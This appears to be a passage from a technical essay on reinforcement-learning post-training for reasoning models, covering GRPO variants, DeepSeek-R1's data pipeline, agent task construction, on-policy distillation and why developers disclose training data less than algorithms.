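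- Allowing responses of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it to 0.645.
- Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses also raised it to 0.645.

The longer responses and bigger batch slowed early progress, raising C_mid from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000, so anyone who stopped after a short run would have rejected both changes. By contrast, different ways of scaling the advantages performed about the same, including Liu and colleagues' proposal to remove the standard deviation. The formula does have a difficulty bias, but it seems to have had little practical effect in these runs.

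### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The question is hard to settle with an ordinary language model because nobody outside the developer knows what it was trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch in a miniature language of letters.

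In this language, a rule might allow b to expand into dff, or dff to contract back into b. The model was pretrained on chains of these single steps. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it had to contract a long string to the one letter that the string came from. It earned a reward of 1 if it wrote its steps in the right format and finished with the right letter, even if the steps were invalid. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

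Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check how the model solved them. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as contracting bae directly to a, which combines the rules that turn ae into c and bc into a. These shortcuts gradually became more common, and the model used them more often than single steps after about 12,500 training iterations.

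The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate its successful ones. This worked faster at first but levelled off, and the model learned many invalid shortcuts. GRPO can discourage such shortcuts because it also trains on the failures. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two correct responses and six wrong ones, an invalid step appears in one correct response and five wrong ones. If length is ignored, the total push on that step is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the five wrong responses and trains the model to copy the step from the correct one.

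Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into strategies that a model almost never used before, but not that it always will. When the researchers changed the mixture of steps in the small model's pretraining, the strategies that emerged later also changed.

### Why this research is easy to publish and check

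A paper can describe a new algorithm of this kind in very little space. Dr. GRPO is GRPO with two terms removed. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which still builds on DAPO more than a year later, restates DAPO's four changes in a short background passage. Anyone can download the Qwen2.5 base models that Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used, and a program can mark answers to the public AIME and MATH problems. Experiments can also take little compute. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for a model of that size in March 2025.

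As a result, researchers can check each other's work. *RL in Name Only* (2025), for example, separately derives the same length bias and reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. Liu and colleagues also read the code of five popular public implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by the length of the response. The PPO formula they were meant to implement does not include this step, so the published equation alone would not have revealed it.

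Other researchers can also easily test published settings. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO worked poorly on their model with the clipping range from its original paper, and they had to use a range roughly ten times larger. Because the original range was public, they could identify the problem and report a better value.

### Why a visible algorithm does not explain a gain

These experiments show which algorithm works better on a particular model and set of tasks. The result may not carry over to others, partly because the share of groups that give no signal varies. Dynamic sampling removes those groups, so it should help considerably when a model's answers to most questions in a dataset are either all right or all wrong. It would help little on a dataset already filtered for that model, so the same algorithm could look like a major advance in one paper and a minor one in another.

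The starting model matters even more. If it never produces a correct answer, there is no reward to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved a small Llama model, but worked much better after extra pretraining on mathematics. They also showed how much the apparent gain can depend on the wording around a question. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with DeepSeek's prompt format, 24.2% with Qwen's own format, and 33.1% with the bare question. Training brought all three versions to roughly 40%, a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points depending on the format. Reporting only the 32-point gain would credit reinforcement learning with ability the model already had.

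In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the training algorithm (GRPO), the starting model and the number of tasks the same, and changed only the mixture of tasks. The tasks were synthetic puzzles about people and objects that varied in the length of reasoning required and the amount of distracting detail. Mixtures that covered both kinds of difficulty gave broader gains than those that covered only one. For puzzles that required working backwards to a missing event, some mixtures made the model worse than before at difficulty levels they did not cover. The researchers pretrained their own 107-million-parameter model because, with an off-the-shelf model, they could not have separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the unknown pretraining data.

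In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review more than 150 studies and reports and argue that "optimizer visibility is not causal isolation." In other words, knowing which algorithm trained a model does not show that the algorithm caused its performance. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral and several other models describe many of the same ingredients, including SFT on long traces, distillation and algorithms similar to GRPO. But models trained with the same disclosed framework can still differ in their questions, the sources of their traces, their task environments and their verifiers. If two companies use GRPO with identical settings and one gets a much better model, GRPO can't be the reason for the difference, but a reader who saw only the better model's report might well assume that it was.

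This argument is convincing for comparisons between companies' reports. It is weaker against a careful ablation, which changes only the algorithm and keeps the model, questions and verifier the same. Such an experiment identifies a cause, but only for that setting. Li and colleagues add that some base models improve even with spurious rewards while others do not, which is another reason to be careful about generalising from one model.

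Li and colleagues have weaker evidence for their suggestion that the data mostly determines a model's performance ceiling and the algorithm mostly determines how efficiently the model reaches it. They base this partly on ScaleRL. But Khatri and colleagues define ScaleRL's curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they used the same collection of mathematics problems throughout, so they did not measure the effect of changing the collection. In their first round of tests, changes to the objective and the numerical precision also raised the ceiling. The suggestion may still be right, but showing that would require a study that varied the data at a similar scale. Li and colleagues themselves say that their review does not establish causal rankings.

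### What the papers leave out

ScaleRL describes its algorithm unusually thoroughly, but outsiders cannot reproduce the model to which it was applied. Before the reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on what they call "a curated data mix of reasoning traces". They report removing trivial questions, traces longer than 12,000 tokens and overlaps with two benchmarks, but they do not say which teacher wrote the traces or where the questions came from. This stage was a substantial part of the training, with the model processing about 32 billion tokens. The code they released fits the curves but does not run the training.

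Khatri and colleagues point out that companies' reports on models such as Magistral and Kimi k1.5 describe the reinforcement-learning recipe but contain few experiments showing why the developers' choices were better than the alternatives. Lambert warns that a developer may also have used a technique without mentioning it, so its absence from a report is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

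Infrastructure is harder to publish than an equation, and it can change the result. ScaleRL's standard runs used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate responses and 16 to update the model. The two groups ran different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these errors entered the ratio ρ in the objective. The more precise final layer was a fix for this mismatch, and it raised the baseline recipe's ceiling by 9 percentage points. A researcher who copied the objective without the fix could easily conclude that the algorithm was worse than it is.

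The system also limited which algorithms Khatri and colleagues could test. They could not run DAPO's dynamic sampling efficiently, because each GPU that generated responses had a fixed share of the questions and could delay the others while it looked for replacements. Instead, they used a larger batch and dropped the groups with no signal. They believe this gave DAPO a slight advantage, if anything, but their version of DAPO lacks the step that produced the largest gain in the original paper.

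Other problems appeared only in long runs or with larger models. Training often became unstable when 10% to 15% of the responses reached the length limit. GSPO sometimes collapsed partway through a run. Going back to an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, and the researchers never found a bug that explained it.

Commercial runs are now much larger than any of these. Beam's main run used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the longest ScaleRL run. The tasks also differ. Khatri and colleagues worked mostly on mathematics, with some programming, and left tasks where a model acts over many turns for future research.

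## How reasoning data is generated and which steps reports leave out

A phrase like ScaleRL's "curated data mix" summarizes many steps. A team has to find or create questions, choose a model to answer them and decide how many answers to collect. It then checks and filters the answers, removes questions that also appear in benchmarks, and decides how much of each subject to include. DeepSeek has described much of this process for R1, in enough detail that readers can tell what it left out.

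### The five models behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in rounds, using the model from one round to write data for another. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the finished model, for R1-Zero (which had no SFT) and for three intermediate models.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of rewritten traces from R1-Zero | 59.0% |
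| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1, aimed at reasoning | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% |

To make Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it purely by imitation, yet the result came within two points of the finished R1 on AIME. So someone with the 800,000 examples could get most of R1's ability in competition mathematics without reinforcement learning, although the model that generated the examples still needed it. The final round of reinforcement learning mostly improved answers to everyday requests, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests such answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

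### From a question to a training example

DeepSeek took its mathematics questions from examinations and competitions, and its science and logic questions from textbooks and websites. It also turned programming problems into logic puzzles and generated some puzzles itself, such as ciphers.

Programming problems needed more preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, contest sites that do not publish their test cases. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions time out. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The supplement prints the instruction for writing the tests, so another team could follow the method. But that team would also need to know which incorrect submissions DeepSeek used, because the final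 tests are only good at catching mistakes like the ones in those submissions.

A reader can't tell whether the reinforcement-learning data includes 17,000 or 25,000 programming questions. The table lists 17,000 under "Algorithm and Bug Fixing", but the text below it gives 17,000 algorithm questions "along with 8k bug fixing problems".

A team can also invent its questions. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a public dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One large model wrote questions that were too alike, even when the researchers varied its instructions, so they fine-tuned a smaller model to write each question to a random specification. The specification covers six properties, such as difficulty and the kind of person asking. In a fifth of cases, it calls for an answer that refuses, corrects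 the question or hedges. Without these cases, a model would learn that every question has a confident answer. The researchers publish the specification and its probabilities. With only the finished examples, a reader could count the refusals but couldn't tell whether the researchers had planned that number.

Li and colleagues point out that the choice of teacher affects how a student model breaks a problem into parts, expresses doubt and decides when to stop, as well as whether its answers are right. DeepSeek wanted R1's reasoning to read naturally, so human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using those as examples, and people checked the results. This is why R1 tends to write "I", where R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style reflects its own engineering and does not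 show human-like intelligence. If DeepSeek had not described the rewriting, a reader could easily have credited the style to reinforcement learning.

Most of the 800,000 examples came from the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning on rewritten traces, apparently Dev2. DeepSeek does not list this model among its released models. Another part of the supplement says the examples were generated with R1, but DeepSeek trained on these examples to make R1. SYNTH is far more open but has a similar gap. The main description of its pipeline names the small models that wrote the final data, but identifies the model that taught them only as "a frontier LLM".

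The next choice is how many responses to sample for each question. DeepSeek sampled "multiple responses" and kept only correct ones, but it does not say how many it sampled or whether it kept every correct response or just one. The number of samples affects which questions stay in the dataset. If the teacher solves a hard question 10% of the time, four independent attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one correct response, while 64 have a 99.9% chance. A team that samples four times will therefore end up with an easier dataset than one that samples 64 times, even with the same questions and teacher.

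The sampling software can also affect what a model learns. DeepSeek's computers may interrupt a model halfway through a response to make room for more urgent work. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted responses would teach the model to write less, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption and would therefore fill the data. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved. Few people would guess that a scheduling rule could have this effect, so the disclosure is useful.

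DeepSeek's check for mathematics was fairly simple: a public algebra program compared each final answer with the reference. Where a fixed rule wouldn't work, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In the supplement's example of this instruction, a correct answer must have no errors or omissions, and an incorrect one must have major errors or miss the point completely. An answer with a small slip fits neither definition, so its verdict depends on the judge model. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report the exact version of a verifier and its known failures, because rules can reject a right answer in an unexpected form and superficial cues can bias a model's verdict.

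After removing wrong answers, DeepSeek filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It does not define "long" or say what share of traces it removed. The supplement describes the difficulty of the mathematics questions only by the level of human competition, from regional contests to international Olympiads. Li and colleagues argue that difficulty only has meaning relative to a particular model, since a question can be impossible for one model and trivial for another. They want each dataset to include the model's success rate, the number of attempts, the sampling temperature, the verifier and the date of the estimate.

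DeepSeek gave much more detail about how it made the training data for its helpfulness reward model. It showed DeepSeek-V3 pairs of responses and asked which was better, four times per pair and in random order. It averaged the verdicts and kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, and ended up with 66,000 pairs. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in Nature, describes all this in one paragraph. A similar paragraph about the reasoning traces would have answered most of the questions above.

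To keep benchmark questions out of the training data, DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive units (a 10-gram) with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. DeepSeek also took its post-training mathematics data only from competitions held before 2023. It admits that 10-gram matching misses paraphrases, so a test question with different names and wording could remain in the training data. Its description of the 800,000 examples does not mention removing near-duplicate questions.

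The last choice is the mixture of subjects. DeepSeek gives the number of examples and their average length for each subject, so readers can calculate each subject's share of the tokens.

| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
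| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

General requests make up more than a fifth of the examples but only 6% of the text. The full set has about 4.3 billion tokens, while Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning dataset from 2023, has around 10 million, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

DeepSeek does not explain the mixture, and its account seems to leave out some selection. Its reinforcement-learning data has similar numbers of mathematics and science questions (26,000 and 22,000), but its SFT data has 39 times as many mathematics examples as science examples. DeepSeek must have used many more mathematics questions for SFT, kept many more traces per mathematics question, or both. These options would produce quite different datasets, and a team trying to reproduce the work would have to guess which one DeepSeek used.

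### What peer review added

Much of this detail was not in the report that DeepSeek posted in January 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added information about the kinds of training data and the model's safety after comments from Nature's referees. The supplement also gave the cost for the first time, $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Creating the SFT data cost about $10,000, or 3% of the total. The $10,000 covers only computing, not annotators' pay or the cost of training the teacher model. Training R1-Zero alone cost $202,000.

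Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That seems fair for the algorithms, but less so for the data. Guo and colleagues write that the supplement details their "complete data-generation methodology", but it omits the number of attempts, the filtering thresholds and the origin of the mixture. Their data availability statement offers only reinforcement-learning prompts and "data samples" from rejection sampling (the step that kept correct responses). The other version of the report has an unfilled address for the full data, next to which DeepSeek says it uploaded the data as an attachment during review. The referees may therefore have had a dataset that readers still can't get. Neither version says where to get all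 800,000 examples, the intermediate model that wrote most of them, or the attempts that DeepSeek rejected.

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe would work without OpenAI's reasoning examples. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy OpenAI, but only a record of where each example came from could show whether it did.

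### Building tasks for agents

A mathematics question needs only text and an answer, but a task for an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) needs more. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, lists four parts: a world in which the model can act, an intent, a set of tools and a grader. His example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software problems. A developer who wants similar tasks for training has to build them in much the same way.

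SWE-bench began with a little over 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 Python projects. It kept only those that the project had accepted, that referred to a reported issue and that altered a test, because the issue describes the task and the test is used to grade solutions. Only 11,407 pull requests, or about one in eight, qualified. Recreating and running each project as it was at the time then failed for about 80% of these candidates, because some packages could not be rebuilt and others crashed. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

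Many of these tasks were still faulty. A year later, OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 of them, chosen at random. The reviewers flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems, and OpenAI released 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. A later audit of a suspicious subset found that about a sixth of the 500 were also broken. If the reviewed tasks were typical, only about 560 of the 2,294 tasks were sound, or 0.6% of the pull requests the project started with.

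Hall says that this work "looks less like curation and more like manufacturing". To repeat it, a second team would need more than a list of the pull requests. It would also need the rebuilt software, because old packages disappear, and the reviewers' reasons for rejecting tasks, because the automatic checks missed more than 1,100 bad ones in the sample alone.

Li and colleagues complain that developers often delete failed actions and retries from agents' records before using them for SFT, although these steps can show which decision made the attempt succeed. They recommend publishing episodes that someone else can replay step by step. DeepSeek has the technology to do this. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computers at once, records every command and its result, and can replay any past session. The section on this system explains how it loads files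 and saves memory but does not list the tasks that run on it.

### Distillation from many teachers

In the newest recipes, it is harder to say what the training data is. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had six specialists, each trained with reinforcement learning. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), DeepSeek combined them through supervised fine-tuning on their outputs, then one mixed round of reinforcement learning. For V4, it replaced the mixed round with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi had introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash.

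"On-policy" means that the student trains on responses it generates itself. In ordinary SFT on a teacher's traces, the student trains only on the teacher's steps. If it later makes a mistake while generating its own response, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, so another mistake becomes more likely. Lambert draws an analogy to an older result from robotics-style imitation learning. In that result, the total error can grow with the square of a response's length when the student learns only from the teacher's steps, but only in proportion to the length when it trains on its own attempts. He calls this an analogy because the proof's assumptions do not fit language models well.

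In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the software compares its probabilities for each token with the teacher's. DeepSeek's objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i. For a single token, the divergence is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. Suppose that, after "58 + 19 =", the student gives 60% to "77" and 40% to "67", while the teacher gives them 97% and 3%. The divergence is 0.60 · log(0.60/0.97) + 0.40 · log(0.40/0.03), or about 0.75. The wrong answer causes the entire penalty, because the student often writes something that the teacher almost never would. This version is the reverse KL. The forward version, which corresponds to SFT on a teacher's outputs, swaps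 the two models and mainly penalises the student for missing what the teacher would write.

The same quantity can serve as a reward. Lambert gives the advantage of a token that the student has written as

A = log q − log p

In the example, writing "77" has an advantage of log(0.97/0.60) = +0.48, and "67" has log(0.03/0.40) = −2.59. These advantages can be used in the same kind of update as in GRPO, except that each token gets its own. DeepSeek found that scoring only the tokens the student wrote made training noisy and often unstable, so it compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

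The method uses the rollouts and updates of reinforcement learning, but the information comes from a teacher, as it does with synthetic data. There is no finished dataset to publish. Even if DeepSeek released every response the student generated, another student would generate different ones and would still need the teachers to score them. V3.2's specialists produced traces that DeepSeek could have published, whereas repeating V4's training would require the specialists themselves, which are missing.

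The equation also doesn't show how the teachers are weighted for each question, which is an important choice. It gives each teacher a single weight, but DeepSeek explains that the student should learn mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist. Lambert's version of the formula lets the weights change with the question. DeepSeek mentions sorting its training samples by teacher, which suggests that it assigns each question to one specialist, but it does not state the rule or give any of the weights.

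A model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information. Lambert describes how the company Cursor trained its programming model, Composer 2.5, this way. The model reviewed its own attempts using a list of common bugs, and Cursor used the written feedback in training. Anyone repeating this would need the list.

### Six recipes from 2026

Lambert and Timbers compare how six developers describe their post-training. The last column below follows from the stages they list.

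| Model | Post-training stages | What an outsider would need to repeat them |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, then about six specialists, then on-policy distillation | SFT data and the specialists |
| Kimi K2.5 | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images | SFT data, tasks and verifiers |
| GLM-5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, with distillation between stages | SFT data, tasks, verifiers and earlier checkpoints |
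| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists, then on-policy distillation | The specialists and the rule for assigning questions |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists | SFT data and both sets of specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists, then SFT on their traces, then more reinforcement learning | The specialists' traces, tasks and verifiers |

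Four of the six developers train separate specialists, and three of those four merge them by on-policy distillation. The fourth, Microsoft, uses a method that leaves a conventional dataset, which it could in principle release. Developers use specialists partly because separate teams can work on mathematics, programming and other subjects at the same time, but this also spreads knowledge of how the data was generated across many teams.

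The survey covers training stages, not data, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives more detail about training than about data. For the larger V4 model, DeepSeek gives the peak learning rate for pretraining (0.0002), the largest batch (94.4 million tokens) and the number of layers. It describes the data as more than 32 trillion tokens of "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories", without giving proportions. It says that it added agent data partway through, but not how much.

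The account of V4's post-training is similarly incomplete. DeepSeek refers readers to its earlier papers for the specialists' GRPO settings, but does not give the number of questions or a full list of the domains. For tasks that are hard to check, the model grades responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains its grading ability at the same time, but the passage includes no example of the criteria. R1's supplement had a table of question totals for five subjects. Comparable disclosure for V4 would require a similar table for each specialist, but the section about them has none.

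At other companies, disclosure ranges from NVIDIA's large public datasets to OpenAI's use of the words "synthetic data" in its California statement. According to *It's All Training*, many frontier labs have built synthetic pretraining datasets that contain reasoning traces, and none of these datasets is public.

Fully open projects document their data much better, but they may be documenting a simpler process. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in the Interconnects interview that the team added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe because a more complicated one would have stretched the organisation too far. He thinks the result was strong but not representative of what frontier labs do. He also says that even a fully detailed frontier recipe would be "definitely still hard to modify and study."

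## Why data generation is documented less than reinforcement learning

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The average score was 31% on the twelve questions about how a company acquired its training data, two of which concern synthetic data, and 15% on the five about the data itself, such as its size and mix of subjects. About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and the objective of each stage. The index covers all of a model's training, so it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, but the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and ScaleRL show a similar pattern.

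There are five plausible explanations. More than one can be true, but they predict different omissions, so they can be checked against what developers leave out.

### Data as a competitive advantage

A company has little reason to publish what makes its model better than a rival's. If most of that advantage comes from data, the company can publish its algorithm without losing much of its lead, but it will keep its data private.

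Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared how much model recipes and data each contributed to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations from different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Collections available by 2025, such as Ultra-FineWeb, start from scrapes of the whole web and use much better filters, for example a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text.

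The largest runs used 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, roughly a working day for one modern data-centre GPU. At that size, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, meaning that a model needed a twelfth of the computing to reach the same score. Better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han found that the two effects were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a combined gain of about 44 times. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of that gain (log 12.0 / log 44.4). Patel and Han instead describe the result as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that ratio overstates the difference because efficiency gains multiply.

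The result may not carry over to reasoning data. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that the main value of many model improvements was to make very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. They did not test synthetic data or any form of post-training. Reasoning traces also differ from a web crawl because their quality depends on a teacher model and a verifier, and the experiment had no counterpart to either. The study is good evidence that data is valuable, but all the collections it used were public, as were the less valuable recipes.

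The evidence from post-training is less exact but supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 article for Interconnects, Lambert advised readers not to fixate on the algorithms companies used, because the companies chose them mostly for simplicity. A member of the Llama 3 team had described a simple training loop to which separate groups, such as those for coding and mathematics, contributed data. Lambert also wrote that Ai2 noticed faster progress once it gave data more priority. He called the human-written datasets of the time "costly and guarded", and thought Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on human preference data.

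Some buyers of training tasks evidently think it is worth paying extra to keep those tasks from their rivals. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell task environments. Two founders independently told them that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Part of the difference makes up for sales the seller gives up, and it is unclear how many deals are exclusive. Barber and Denain also report that labs build some tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

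Companies also make this argument in court, where it clearly serves their interests. xAI told a federal judge that California's disclosure law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land (2026).

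The main problem with this explanation is that companies give away other valuable things. DeepSeek published the weights of its best models and GRPO, which its competitors now use. IBM scored 100% on both groups of data questions in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that a company's own choice is a core factor in how much it discloses. IBM is not typical, though. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know where a model's data came from, so disclosure could itself be a competitive advantage.

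### Equations and pipelines

The second explanation is that the algorithm is easier to describe than the data pipeline, even for a developer with nothing to hide. GRPO's objective fits on one line, and a table of settings covers most of the remaining details. A data pipeline can't be summarized this way because people make thousands of small decisions about particular subjects, sources and failures when building it.

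In the Interconnects interview, Lambert says that companies and nonprofits ask him for advice on post-training, but he can't see how to give it without spending twenty hours a week on the details of their recipe. He suspects that an organisation's structure often strongly affects its recipe, as it did with Olmo 3, although this is never stated very explicitly in papers. Timbers, who worked on that model with him, thinks the recipe for a specialist model evolves naturally through repeated experiments, and that the most complicated part is writing down the history.

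NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra gives an example of how the way a company organises its work affects the result. NVIDIA found that it could not simply merge teachers trained through substantially different pipelines into one student. It suspected that different SFT data had given the models different styles of reasoning, and that the teachers therefore gave poor guidance on the student's attempts. The problem arose because NVIDIA had developed the teachers and the student in parallel. To understand this, an outsider would need to know which team had used which data and when, which a diagram of the training stages would not show.

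Pipeline complexity is a weaker explanation when the missing detail is a single number, such as how many responses DeepSeek sampled per question. Developers can also publish a pipeline without describing it in prose, since it already exists as prompts, scripts and settings files. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the Marin project tracked more than 100 post-trained versions of one model, each with its data, code and design decisions. Complexity explains why a paper can't convey all of a pipeline and why outsiders struggle to use even a full account, but not why developers keep the files private.

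### Tasks have to be made or bought

Hall attributes the shortage of open post-training data to a lack of raw material. Pretraining needs documents, and people had already written an enormous number of them for other reasons. The nonprofit Common Crawl, which has archived web pages since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes, supplied about 60% of GPT-3's training data. Post-training needs tasks, and most human work does not leave a task behind, because people change their goals as they work and the same conditions never quite occur again. Hall compares this to oral storytelling, in which each telling is a separate event and a written copy preserves only one version.

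Software is the exception because programmers already save old versions of their work, write tests for it and package the system it runs on. For this reason, Hall is not surprised that AI agents learned programming first. Even so, only 2.5% of the pull requests collected for SWE-bench became tasks. According to Barber and Denain, demand is now growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, which has a much smaller public record to build on.

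Since nobody can download these tasks, developers make or buy them. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some clone websites for agents to practise on, at about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these sites. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack at around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, so a set of 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million, and several times more with exclusive rights. Feuer writes that newer AI companies have dealt with the lack of public data by buying closed datasets from brokers. A company that has paid this much under a contract is unlikely to post what it bought online.

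But a buyer can often describe a dataset that it can't share. Under the transparency index, a company can generally get the point for a question by stating clearly that an agreement prevents it from disclosing the answer. Average scores on the data questions were still low, so contracts can't be the whole reason. In some cases the buyer may not know the answer, which might be why NVIDIA lists the generating model as "Undisclosed" for some datasets it bought.

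Hall's argument also applies better to tasks than to traces. Once DeepSeek had its questions and a teacher, generating the 800,000 SFT examples for R1 cost about $10,000 in computing. Scarcity is a good reason for a company to withhold a hand-built environment, but not to omit a description of how it filtered the traces.

### What researchers get credit for

Research on data has had a reputation for low status for years. One dataset builder interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that "data is kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) cites earlier studies in which researchers reported choosing topics partly by what data was available, because data work is hard and brings relatively little prestige. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) compares datasets to networks and testing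 tools, which people take for granted while they work and blame when they fail, and calls on the field to recognise and reward papers about data.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) explains why researchers might sensibly prefer to work on models. Public code and pretrained weights make experiments cheap, standard datasets make results easy to compare, and leaderboards show how they rank. New data costs more to collect, and a careful study of it may not produce the best score on a familiar benchmark. The paper is about image processing, but the same conditions hold for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which helps explain how Liu and colleagues could test their version of GRPO in 27 hours. By contrast, a researcher comparing two ways of writing reasoning traces has to generate both sets first, then train a model on each.

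Even interested readers can find data documentation dull. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert describes NVIDIA's report as mostly a list of methods for making teachers, with about 15 pages on different domains. He considers it useful but "less of a fun read".

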